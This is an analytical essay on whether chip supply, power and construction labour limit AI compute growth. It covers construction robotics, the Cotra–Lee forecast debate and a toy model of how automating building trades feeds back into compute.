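The Samsung engineer estimates that if AI could do all computer-based office work at ten times human speed, growth in the world's chip output would rise only from 7 percent a year to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent over the next two or three years. Growth in advanced chips would rise from 14 percent to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. Both estimates increase the current growth rate by 20 to 30 percent, an adjustment the engineer admits is a guess.

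The argument that chip factories would limit an AI takeoff depends on equipment supply, trial production and processes that take a fixed time. AI could plan ASML's production of lithography machines better, but suppliers would still have to expand, and technicians would still have to assemble and test each machine. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the fab.

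Trial production is slow because the steps interact in ways that engineers can't fully predict. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day. Engineers therefore have to run wafers, find the defects, adjust the machines and try again, and each run can take months.

Suppose reaching a good yield takes six rounds, each with ten weeks of processing and three weeks of analysis, for a total of 18 months. Instant analysis would cut that only to 14 months. If AI also chose its experiments so well that three rounds were enough, the work would take seven months. How much AI helps therefore depends mainly on whether it can learn more from each run, by testing more variations at once or by predicting which changes will work. The engineer doubts that simulations could replace the runs, because nobody can model all the interactions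 accurately enough.

The fixed durations are a weaker argument. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, which is about 3 percent of a three-year project. Testing new equipment for faults that appear over time takes weeks or months, but crews can test many machines together. A fixed assembly time generally delays the first extra machine without limiting how many a company can make each year, because workers can assemble more in parallel. ASML plans to make 30 percent more machines in 2027, even though no one has automated its engineers' work.

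The engineer also doubts that humanoid robots would help much. Fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. Technicians can qualify in eight weeks to two years, so the engineer thinks their shortage is a training problem that AI could help solve. This counts against the claim that expanding chip supply will depend on robots, though it applies more to running fabs than to building them.

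The growth rates are less reliable than the reasons behind them. TSMC expects its capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its newest kind, to more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). It also plans to build or expand nine plants a year, twice its earlier pace, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2 nm'de gaza basıyor* (2026). These plans don't disprove the 14 percent estimate for all advanced chips, because a new process grows quickly from a small base. But they suggest that growth depends heavily on what customers will pay.

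The supply of AI chips can also grow faster than total chip output if fabs shift wafers to them from phones and computers. If AI chips used a quarter of advanced wafers, for example, their share could at most quadruple. After that, the supply of AI compute could grow only through higher wafer output, better yields and better chip designs. AI might improve designs and yields long before it could build fabs, so Forethought treats chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops.

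### Whether people or their know-how limit fabs

The dispute over Arizona's installers raises a wider question about how much of the knowledge in a fab is written down. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine.

Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks restarting the fabs might take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. He also doubts that automation would make a fab run much faster, since fabs have probably automated most routine tasks already. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, replied that a shortage of trained workers always comes up as an obstacle when the United States tries to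 expand chipmaking. Lee suggested the real difficulty might be moving Taiwanese expertise to America.

Cotra replies that the main gain would come from building more fabs, not from running each one faster. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so automating the tasks that slow expansion would be very profitable. That profit could motivate developers to train AI on the undocumented knowledge. Or more capable systems could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

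TSMC's experience in Arizona partly supports both Lee and Cotra. The company solved its installation problem partly by flying in people who already knew the work, which fits Lee's view that know-how is scarce. But if the second fab starts up on schedule, TSMC will have transferred much of that knowledge to a new country within a few years, rather than the decades in Lee's example. The experts were still alive to teach it, as they would be in Cotra's scenario.

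Both of Cotra's routes have drawbacks. Learning by trial and error is slow when a trial takes months, and spoiled wafers are expensive. Training on existing know-how requires cooperation from TSMC, which guards control of its production. When its chief executive, C.C. Wei, discussed working with Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Texas, he insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab itself. Chipmakers could instead train AI for their own use. ASML already uses AI to diagnose machine faults and plan the order of production steps.

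### Memory and packaging

An AI processor needs fast memory, which sits beside it in stacks of chips called high-bandwidth memory. Joining the stacks and the processor in one unit is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. Dean assumed in a forecast for *AI 2027* that memory and packaging would limit the supply of AI chips.

Memory is scarce. TheStreet reports that prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. High-bandwidth memory earns several times more per wafer, so the three main producers converted factory lines to it, which left less memory for consumer devices. Conversion gives AI companies more memory without new buildings, but the number of lines that can be converted is limited.

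Memory makers are now expanding. ASML expects its sales of equipment for memory to grow by about 75 percent in 2026, and on its July call it attributed the growth to both high-bandwidth and standard memory. Memory makers bought 46 percent of its equipment by value in the third quarter. They still have to install those machines and raise yields, so some of the extra output may not arrive until 2027 or 2028.

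It is harder to judge whether packaging is still the step that most limits chip production. TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by 80 percent in 2027, according to DonanımHaber, which also reports that demand for large packaged chips has risen sixfold. The first figure covers a single future year and the second covers an unspecified period, so they aren't directly comparable.

### Chips compared with buildings and power

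In June 2026 Wei said that demand had outgrown supply and that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Wei expects the world's supply of chips to trail AI demand for years. ASML's customers also expect shortages through at least 2028.

These companies profit from the belief that chips are scarce. Their full order books alone can't show that chips are the binding constraint, because a developer may order chips for a building that won't have power until 2028. The rise in memory prices is better evidence, since buyers would have less reason to bid so much for immediate delivery if they had nowhere to run the chips. But some buyers may have been stockpiling, and phone and computer makers were bidding too.

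The very low vacancy rate in the main US markets suggests that data centers are scarce too. But rented halls that are still empty don't count as vacant, so the rate can't show how many buildings still lack chips.

Where developers can get power, they have a strong reason to finish buildings before the chips arrive, because idle chips lose value much faster than an empty building does. A gigawatt of chips loses about $6 billion in value a year. The rest of the data center costs about $14 billion and, if it lasts 20 years, loses about $700 million a year. A company that regularly has chips sitting idle for lack of a building has probably met an obstacle that money can't quickly remove, such as a grid connection or a permit.

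Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the supply of chips, including memory, limits the world's installed compute more than power or permits do, though power and permits limit particular sites. That could change soon, because chip output should rise sharply in 2027 if TSMC and the memory makers meet their plans, while a new grid connection in some cities takes seven years or more. Counting the AI chips in storage and the powered halls without chips would show whether chips or power are scarcer, but the companies that own them don't publish those numbers.

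## How much building work machines can do now

Tradespeople build the fabs, power plants and data centers that new compute requires, so machines that could do their work would ease several shortages at once. In a later part of his series on the AI industrial explosion, Binder estimates how much of this work machines could do. He assumes that AI can already do any remote job and asks what machines it would need for everything else.

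Binder starts from the jobs that a self-expanding industrial economy would need. Such an economy mostly produces machinery, materials and buildings, so it would need machinists, assemblers and construction workers but almost no waiters, teachers or lawyers. He then uses O*NET, an American database that splits each occupation into activities. He weights each activity by the number of people who do it and sorts the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

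| What the task requires | Share of tasks | Example from a data center site |
|---|---|---|
| No body, because the task disappears or a remote worker could do it | More than half | Ordering parts, writing reports |
| Control of a vehicle or other machine | 6% | Driving an excavator |
| Perception | 8% | Reading a meter |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Connecting a cable |

Factories account for half of the manual work, and they suit robots because engineers can arrange the parts and machines to remove variation. Another 32 percent is outdoor field work. The remaining 18 percent, about 6 percent of all labor in this economy, is installing, maintaining and repairing equipment. Binder considers these jobs especially hard to automate because breakdowns are not routine, workers have to fit around whatever is already there, and the space is often cramped. He also thinks fitting out a building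 has more in common with this work than with pouring a slab. The stage of data center construction that uses the most skilled labor therefore falls into his hardest category.

Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail at a few percent of the work. The hardest tasks are those done by feel, where the worker can't see, and those that involve routing cables or other floppy things. He expects these to be a minority of installation and repair work. But if "a few percent" means 3 percent of all labor, and most of that is installation and repair, these tasks could be close to half of installation and repair work.

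The estimate has other weaknesses. Binder writes that a rigorous answer would grade construction tasks one at a time, from already demonstrated to hard, and that he hasn't done this. He infers that machines could do the work because most of it is coarse and heavy. His shares also count tasks instead of hours. If three of an occupation's ten listed activities are manual, it counts as 30 percent manual, even if workers spend most of the day on those three. And because he assumes an AI system as capable as a human remote worker, his figures describe what machines could do if they were controlled much better than they are now.

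### An electrician's day

The data center developer Giga advertised for an electrician to install transformers, switchgear, backup batteries and generators. The electrician also bends conduit (the metal pipe that protects cables), pulls cable through it, connects the ends and helps bring the system into service.

The day begins with reading drawings, which AI can do without a body, and some robots already mark digital plans on the site. EC&M's *How Cobots Are Changing Electrical Job Sites* describes a small wheeled robot, TinySurveyor, that marks up to 600 points an hour, according to its manufacturer. One user says that this work used to take a surveyor and then a crew of three with a tape measure and paint, and that it now takes one surveyor, who also makes sure the robot doesn't get stuck. For indoor work, Dusty Robotics sells a robot that prints layouts on floors, ten times faster than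 a person and accurate to a sixteenth of an inch, according to company figures in Robot Today's *Construction Robots*. Neither robot helps much when workers find a pipe in a cable's planned route.

The toolmaker DeWalt and the startup August Robotics built a drilling robot that has worked in real data centers. It drives itself across a concrete floor and drills the holes that anchor server racks and equipment supports. A large data center needs more than 10,000 such holes. Fast Company's *This simple robot could drastically speed up data center construction* reports that workers can take two months to drill them, while three or four robots need days. At 80 seconds for each small hole, four robots running day and night would drill 10,000 in two to three days, which is consistent with the article's figure. In pilot projects the robots drilled more than 90,000 holes with 99.97 percent accuracy,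 which implies about 27 bad ones.

These figures come from DeWalt. *DeWalt Debuts Hole-Drilling Autonomous Robot “Boris” for Data Center Construction* (Thorpe, 2026) reports the company's claim that one technology company saved 80 weeks over ten phases of construction. That would be eight weeks a phase, a large saving if nothing else can proceed until the holes are ready. But the saving in labor is tiny. Four people drilling full-time for two months work about 1,400 hours, compared with the 600,000 hours that Bontigui and colleagues allow for fitting out a 50 MW hall. A contractor could also have saved time by hiring more people to drill.

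Pulling cable is much harder to automate. Electricians already use powered pullers, but someone still has to thread the line, feed the cable in and notice when it catches. Roboticists consider handling stiff cable an open problem because it's hard to predict how the cable will bend. Even in factories, people do most of the work of assembling wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and other machines. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but Binder finds none that routes a whole harness.

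The most relevant trials involve the lighter cables that connect servers. Meta has been testing two-armed robots on cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. According to the technology site tbreak, which summarizes a report in WIRED, the robots are slower than technicians, need time to recharge and struggle with cables on the floor. People have to open doors for them. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists other trials, in which robots restart servers and reseat hardware. According to Techstrong IT, the only machines in regular service are simpler ones that move racks and track inventory.

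TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* says in its headline that the robots could replace up to 80 percent of the human workload. That figure is one worker's estimate. According to tbreak, it covers only part of the work and assumes that the cable-swapping robot succeeds. A Meta spokesperson said the industry needs more workers. Microsoft has a more advanced system in a laboratory, with two robot arms. One moves tangled cables aside and the other plugs a transceiver, a small network part, into the port behind them.

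After pulling a power cable, an electrician terminates it by stripping the end, fitting a connector and fastening it inside a cabinet. Machines can do parts of this job when the cable is on a bench or clamped in position. For example, the engineering firm ULC Technologies developed a cable-splicing machine with the New York utility Con Edison, according to The Robot Report. Inside a cabinet, though, the electrician may have to bend a stiff conductor into place and tighten a bolt that is out of sight. This involves several of the things Binder is least sure machines can do: handling material that bends, pushing hard without a firm stance, and working by touch.

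Testing is already partly automatic because instruments take the readings, and software could interpret them. An advertisement on the job site Teal asks a junior technician to run standard tests under a senior colleague, collect the data and help with high-power cable connections. Collecting the data looks easy to automate, but making the connections doesn't, and a mistake there can injure people or destroy equipment. People also still make some of the checks at Meta, because the camera on its inventory robot can't tell red indicator lights from green ones.

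### Robots on building sites

Robots have advanced further in outdoor work, which is heavy and repetitive. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, founded by former Waymo engineers, began running excavators on American sites with nobody in the cab. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) describes three projects in Texas and Nevada. The machines clear land, move earth from high ground to low, and make the rough cuts that precede more careful digging. When one gets stuck, it signals for human help.

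Bedrock had tested the system under supervision for a year. By November 2025 the system was excavating on a 130-acre factory site, according to Construction Digital's *Bedrock Robotics*. The company advertises a kit that can be installed on an existing excavator in a day, but Oitzman reports that for now it deploys only new machines prepared at its headquarters. The published numbers are little help in judging performance. The 1.2 million cubic yards of earth that Construction Dive reports for one project is the size of the whole job, not the amount the robots have dug.

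Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a conventional building takes 18 to 24 months. Groundwork takes four to six of those months. If running excavators at night halved that stage, the building could open two or three months earlier, but it would still need as many hours of work from electricians and pipefitters.

Machines have a longer record on solar farms, where one company's reported field results are more modest than its launch estimates. In 2023 Built Robotics introduced a converted excavator that drives the steel piles under solar panels. The company estimated that the machine and a crew of two could install 300 piles a day, compared with 100 for a conventional team, and work up to five times faster, according to pv magazine (2023). In ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*, its chief executive later said the robots had done 2.5 times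 as much in a week on some projects, running 24 hours a day.

A pile-driving robot that runs around the clock works 120 hours in a five-day week and 168 in a seven-day week. If a conventional crew works 50 hours a week, the robot's hourly output is about the same as the crew's or up to a quarter lower. The gain comes from working at night, which is valuable when a project is late. The contractor Blattner has signed a three-year agreement for dozens of the robots, according to Construction Equipment's *Blattner Deploys Robots on Solar Projects* (2025). ENR calls this the first large-scale deployment, so robotic pile driving is closer to routine use than most construction robotics.

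Robots that set solar panels are at an earlier stage. Rosendin, the electrical contractor at Abilene, has tested a robot arm on tracks that lifts each panel into position, with two more robots to carry the panels. In field trials the system set 60 panels in an hour, and a developer quoted by ENR concludes that it could set 600 in a ten-hour shift. A traditional crew sets 100 to 120. At a site in Danevang, Texas, the system set 350 to 400 panels in a full eight-hour shift, or 44 to 50 an hour, according to Construction Owners. Rosendin says that is three times the rate of a manual crew of three or four.

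Even a threefold gain would help companies that want to use solar power to avoid the gas turbine backlog. A 1 GW data center running on solar power would need at least 4 GW of panels, or 8 million panels of 500 watts each. Crews setting 400 panels a shift would need 20,000 shifts to set them all, instead of about 60,000. But the robot only lifts and positions the panels. People still guide each one into its final place, fasten it and make the electrical connections, so the robot doesn't reduce the electricians' work.

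Surveys of contractors suggest that interest is growing faster than dependable use. Contractor (2026), citing the research firm BuiltWorlds, reports that adoption of robots more than doubled in a year. Construction Dive's *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026) cites the same firm's annual report but puts the growth at 45 percent, and adds that the group running only pilots nearly tripled. The figures probably differ because the two accounts count pilots differently. Daniel Ahmoye, a partner at McKinsey, told Construction Dive that construction robotics is still at an early stage and that small machines repeating one task in a controlled part of the site get the best results.

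Robots are already in routine use in warehouses. Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). This too is a company figure, but it covers years of paid work for many customers. No robot has a comparable record in wiring buildings. A warehouse robot repeats much the same task thousands of times a day, while an electrician's task varies from one connection to the next, and some connections may be hard to reach because a pipe is in the way.

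### Moving the work to a factory

Builders can move work off site instead of waiting for better robots. The contractor DP Electric says the items it prefabricates for data centers include conduit assemblies, feeder sections and complete electrical rooms on steel frames. Suppliers also build cooling equipment with the pumps, valves and pipes already mounted together. The site crew still has to place each module, connect it to its neighbors and test the result.

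Prefabrication is in everyday use, unlike most of the robots, but people still do much of the work. Suppose it moves 60 percent of the 12,000 labor hours per megawatt that fit-out normally takes to a factory, where workers need half as long as a site crew for the same jobs. Each megawatt then takes 4,800 hours on site and 3,600 in the factory, so on-site labor falls by 60 percent but total labor by only 30 percent. This helps a lot in a small city such as Abilene, but less if electricians are scarce across the country.

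The larger benefit may come later, because factory work is easier to automate. In a factory, a robot arm can reach a cabinet from any side, and every cabinet can arrive in the same position. The startup Charge Robotics applies this idea to solar power with a portable factory that assembles sections of a solar farm at the site. According to MIT News, a prototype has built one farm with the installer SOLV Energy.

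Designers could go further and plan buildings for robots. Binder suggests pins that align modules automatically and connectors made for machines to join. Offshore engineers already use such fittings on the seabed, where divers often can't work. If cables run along open trays that a robot can reach, nobody has to thread them through a pipe. Data centers are good candidates because companies build the same hall many times, but the redesign would have to satisfy electrical codes and every supplier whose equipment meets at a joint, and it wouldn't help with buildings designed earlier.

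### Whether hands or control is the limit

A humanoid robot is the most general solution for the work that stays on site, since it could use the same ladders, tools and openings as a person. Unitree's small G1 costs about $13,500, so price is less of an obstacle than ability. Current humanoids can't do much useful work, and roboticists disagree about why.

Rodney Brooks, an eminent roboticist, sees robots' hands as the obstacle. He argues that no robot hand has shown much dexterity in general use, and that today's humanoids won't learn it. Human dexterity relies on touch, and the skin of the hand has about 17,000 receptors for it. Current training methods don't try to reproduce that sense. Training videos, for example, show where fingers move but don't record how hard they press.

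Binder thinks hardware isn't the bottleneck, and cites amputees who weld with simple hooks. A machine doesn't need to grip a drill if engineers mount the drill on its arm. He points out that people with anesthetized fingertips become clumsy but can still lift a full glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye. Others expect robots to compensate for limited touch with different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar alongside cameras.

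Recent progress supports the view that control is the limit, at least for light work. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges that he thought were beyond current robots. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Robot hands hadn't improved much in that time, so the progress must have come from software. Holson has since set harder tasks that no robot has completed.

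A robot's success at folding laundry is a poor guide to whether it can do electrical work, though. Binder notes that recordings of people steering robots by remote control, which show what the robots' bodies can do, include few tasks that require tools or force. He suspects this is because researchers haven't been interested in such tasks, but he isn't sure. Both sides therefore have the least evidence about the work that a data center needs most.

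An experienced electrician could test whether a robot's body is good enough for electrical work by steering it remotely through a hundred cable terminations in real switchgear. If the electrician succeeded at a reasonable speed, the robot would lack only an AI system to replace the operator. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the fault might be in the robot's hands or in a clumsy remote-control system that gives the operator no sense of touch.

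In a research-led takeoff, automated researchers could improve robots' control software quickly, since much of that work happens on computers. One reader of Binder's series argues that inaccurate simulators hold back robot training. Because building better ones takes mainly programming and physics, the reader argues, AI could help well before it matches people at everything. If robots are instead limited by the lack of a durable hand with a good sense of touch, progress will depend more on building prototypes and testing them until they wear out.

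### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI is likely to reach a far more demanding goal, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI: a population of AI systems with enough robots, mines, chip factories and power plants to keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

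Cotra bases her forecast on the view that robots mainly lack good AI to control them. She expects general training to teach one system many physical tasks at around the same time, as it did with writing code, answering questions and holding conversations. Companies are also trying to automate physical and mental work at the same time, and AI that learns quickly could handle unfamiliar jobs. Her forecast doesn't depend only on robots, because very capable AI might invent small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, though Lee thinks that might take decades.

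Lee draws on his reporting about robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profit margins held the company back. He says Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

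He applies the same reasoning to humanoids. A prototype may cost $1 million, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. He expects that producing 100 million to a billion reliable robots will take 10 to 20 years once a good prototype exists.

That isn't a slow rate of growth. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production every year, they would need a little over 13 years to make 100 million in total. The disagreement is mostly about when such growth would begin. Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate such a trend if everyone agreed the robots' bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth would then be fairly predictable, but he didn't think the same was true of how soon the robots would become cheap to repair.

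Few humanoid robots have been made so far. Binder reports that Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025 and that two American companies, Figure and 1X, have opened factories able to make about 10,000 a year. Tesla had promised 10,000 robots for 2025, but Binder wrote in 2026 that they had still not arrived. Shipment figures don't measure how many of the robots do paid work.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra wants measurements of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make, and would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next few years. Lee would watch how many robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would conclude that he was wrong if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs.

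Cotra and Lee disagree about specialized machines. Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain as progress. She wants someone to work out how many people the supply chain still needs, and guesses tens of millions. Lee expects specialized robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while a person does the rest, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people remain essential.

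Construction in 2026 looks more like Lee's picture, though at a much earlier point. The robots that dig, drive piles, drill and lift panels are all specialized, and each still needs a person to rescue it, supply it or finish the job. But building data centers quickly requires much less than self-sufficiency. By Binder's one-task-in-20 argument, machines that did 95 percent of the labor on a site would let the same tradespeople build 20 times as much, as long as the remaining tasks didn't all need the same scarce skill. Today's robots might not meet that condition, because the work they leave includes pulling and terminating power cables, which requires electricians.

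## How slow physical automation feeds back into compute growth

If machines take over building work slowly, AI companies get new compute more slowly, and the AI that could control better machines may also arrive later. A small model with round numbers illustrates how large these effects could be, but it is not a forecast. It assumes that construction is what limits compute growth, although chips may be scarcer at the moment.

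### Power and efficiency

The model takes the relation used earlier for a single cluster and applies it to all the world's AI chips:

installed compute = installed power × computation per watt

The world's AI chips drew more than 10 GW in January 2026, The Decoder reported. Suppose the total reaches 20 GW by the end of 2026 and then keeps doubling every year, while computation per watt grows by a factor of 1.25 a year. Compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 a year. This is close to the recent growth in chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

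Now suppose that builders can't expand, and each year they add the same 10 GW as in 2026.

| Year | Power if it keeps doubling (GW) | Compute growth | Power if additions stay flat (GW) | Compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 | 2.5 times | 30 | 1.9 times |
| 2028 | 80 | 2.5 times | 40 | 1.7 times |
| 2029 | 160 | 2.5 times | 50 | 1.6 times |

Growth slows because each 10 GW addition is a smaller share of a larger total. By the end of 2029, the world has less than a third of the compute it would have had if power had kept doubling, which puts it about 15 months behind that path. If additions stay flat for long enough, compute growth falls toward 1.25 times a year, nearly all of it from better chips.

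### Automating part of the work

Suppose additions to compute are flat because the number of tradespeople is fixed. If machines take over a share s of the hours in each project, people supply only 1 − s of them, so the same crew can build 1/(1 − s) times as much, or twice as much if half the hours are automated.

To keep power doubling every year with a fixed workforce, machines would have to do 50 percent of the construction work in 2027, 75 percent in 2028 and 87.5 percent in 2029. If the workforce grew by 11 percent a year, they would still have to do about 83 percent by 2029. Early automation adds little. Automating the first 20 percent of the work lets a crew build a quarter more, while going from 80 to 90 percent doubles its output.

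### The least automated trade

The formula treats all the work as interchangeable, but an ironworker can't connect switchgear. Suppose machines do 90 percent of the work in every trade except electrical work, where they do 20 percent. The other trades could build ten times as much, but the electricians could build only 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as much. Every building needs wiring, so total output rises by only 25 percent.

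Raising automation in the other trades from 90 to 99 percent would then add nothing to output, whereas raising the electricians' from 20 to 50 percent would increase output from 1.25 to 2 times the original level.

Output could rise much further if workers changed trades. Rosendin's electrical crew at Abilene was 1,800 of the 9,000 workers at peak, or about a fifth. If electrical work still needed 80% of its former human labor and other work needed 10%, each building would need 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 times as much labor, so the same 9,000 people could build 4.2 times as much. But two thirds of them would have to be electricians, so 4,200 ironworkers, pipefitters and others would have to learn a trade that takes four to five years. The robots available so far mostly dig, drill and lift, so the real imbalance between trades could resemble this example.

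### Ordering capacity years in advance

Long lead times also create a risk of overbuilding. If a project takes two years and the developer expects demand to triple every year, it has to order nine times the capacity it needs today. If demand only doubles each year, it will need four times as much, and more than half of the order will be surplus. For a fab that takes four years, the same forecasting error means ordering 81 times today's need when 16 times would be enough.

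AI companies already face this risk. They often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Buying too much hurts their margins, and buying too little drives customers away. Anthropic bought too little, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

Contractors have to recruit apprentices years before they need them as qualified electricians. If construction doubles every year and electricians train for four years, contractors would need to recruit now for 16 times today's volume of work. Few contractors or apprentices would risk relying on that forecast.

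Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, estimates how lead times change with scale. Lead time here is the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, including any construction needed.

| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
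| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Across the table, the lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute and was increasing that amount 2.2-fold each year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

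A long lead time doesn't slow growth by itself. If every project takes three years and companies order 2.2 times as much capacity each year as the year before, the capacity that opens each year also grows 2.2 times, three years behind the orders. Growth slows if lead times keep lengthening, and it slows more if a company waits for the results of one expansion before ordering the next. Epoch AI expects companies to wait, because the returns are uncertain and a mistake could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

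Epoch AI's forecast depends more on cautious investors than on slow construction. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion at 2.2 times a year takes a little over five years. If lead times lengthen by a year per tenfold increase but companies keep placing overlapping orders, it takes about seven. If each 2.2-fold expansion has to wait for the previous one, and the first takes a year, it takes a little over nine, which gives a date close to Epoch AI's.

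Investors have been less cautious than that. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Growth in chip sales may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI reports that the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI also reports that growth in the single-site record had not slowed by June 2026. Growth could still slow later, because a lead time of four or five years couldn't have had its full effect in one year.

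The estimate could also be too long or too short for other reasons. It could be too long because no AI company has to build a leading-edge fab alone. TSMC builds fabs for all its customers and already has several under way. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that lead times grow by only four months per tenfold increase, although the alternative it gives in that passage is eight months, not a year. At four months, the trillion-dollar cluster would take between six and seven years. The estimate could be too short because Epoch AI didn't count the time needed to train workers.

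### Slower compute, later robots

Better robot control probably requires more capable AI, which takes more effective compute, from either more chips or better software. Suppose, for illustration, that robots need AI with 1,000 times today's effective compute to wire a data hall. If software efficiency triples every year and physical compute grows 2.5 times a year, AI will reach that level in 3.4 years. If physical compute grows only 1.7 times a year, it will take 4.2 years, about ten months longer.

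The delay is longer if software progress depends on compute for experiments. If software can improve only as fast as compute grows, the wait for better robots grows from 3.8 years to 6.5. So slow construction could delay them by less than a year or by almost three, depending on how much research can speed up on existing chips.

The next scenario assumes that machines take over another 25 percentage points of construction work for each tenfold increase in effective compute, starting from zero at the end of 2026. It also assumes that software efficiency triples every year, the human workforce stays the same size, and computation per watt still rises by a factor of 1.25 each year.

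| Year | Work automated | Power added (GW) | Total power (GW) | Compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 10 | 30 | 1.9 times |
| 2028 | 19% | 12 | 42 | 1.8 times |
| 2029 | 37% | 16 | 58 | 1.7 times |
| 2030 | 55% | 22 | 80 | 1.7 times |
| 2031 | 72% | 36 | 117 | 1.8 times |
| 2032 | 91% | 110 | 226 | 2.4 times |

Automation advances at an almost constant pace, but compute growth stays below a factor of 2 a year for five years and then jumps, because most of the gain comes when little human work is left. The jump wouldn't happen if machines could never do more than 20 percent of the electrical work and workers couldn't change trades. Annual additions would stop rising at 12.5 GW, and by 2032 compute would be growing by a factor of only 1.4 a year.

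The last row requires roughly 275,000 robots under the earlier staffing assumptions. It also requires the rest of the supply chain, including chips and turbines, to keep up.

### What AI can speed up before it lifts a tool

AI can design a building, draft a permit application or plan a crew's week without robots, so these gains could come years before construction robots do. Some of them save time without adding capacity. Suppose a project spends 12 months on design and permits and 18 on construction, and AI halves the first part. Every later project can then open six months sooner. In a market growing 2.5 times a year, that gives about 1.6 times as much compute on any given date, but the growth rate afterwards doesn't change. If crews are already fully booked, approved sites will wait for them.

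Shorter lead times also make it less risky to order early. If demand triples every year, it will be nearly 16 times today's level when a 30-month project finishes, compared with nine times for a 24-month project.

Better scheduling can also add capacity. If electricians spend a fifth of their day waiting for parts, drawings or another trade, and AI eliminates the waiting, the same people can build 1.25 times as much. Robots that did a fifth of the electricians' work would add the same capacity, but robots help electricians less than any other trade. The scheduling gain happens only once, because there is then no waiting left to eliminate.

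### Growth without new buildings

Slow construction matters less where companies can add compute to buildings they already have. If computation per watt rises 1.25 times a year, a new chip does about three times as much work with the same power as one made five years earlier. Replacing a gigawatt of five-year-old chips with new ones therefore adds two thirds as much compute as putting the new chips in a new building. Replacing three-year-old chips adds about half as much. Older halls may need stronger floors and liquid cooling, so the swap can still require construction, but it needs no new power plant or grid connection.

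Replacing old chips can add little compute during a boom, because few chips are old. When data center power doubles every year, chips installed more than three years ago use only an eighth of it. Replacement can add more once construction slows and the installed chips age.

The model already includes chip replacement, since it applies the yearly efficiency gain to every installed chip. If no chips were replaced, compute with flat additions would grow by a factor of about 1.75 in 2027 and 1.5 in 2028, instead of 1.9 and 1.7.

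Projects already under construction also delay the effect of a labor shortage. If data center power doubles every year and each site takes two years to build, developers with 20 GW in operation must have another 60 GW under construction. A shortage that only stopped them from starting new sites wouldn't reduce compute for two years, but one that pulled electricians off sites already under construction would reduce it much sooner.

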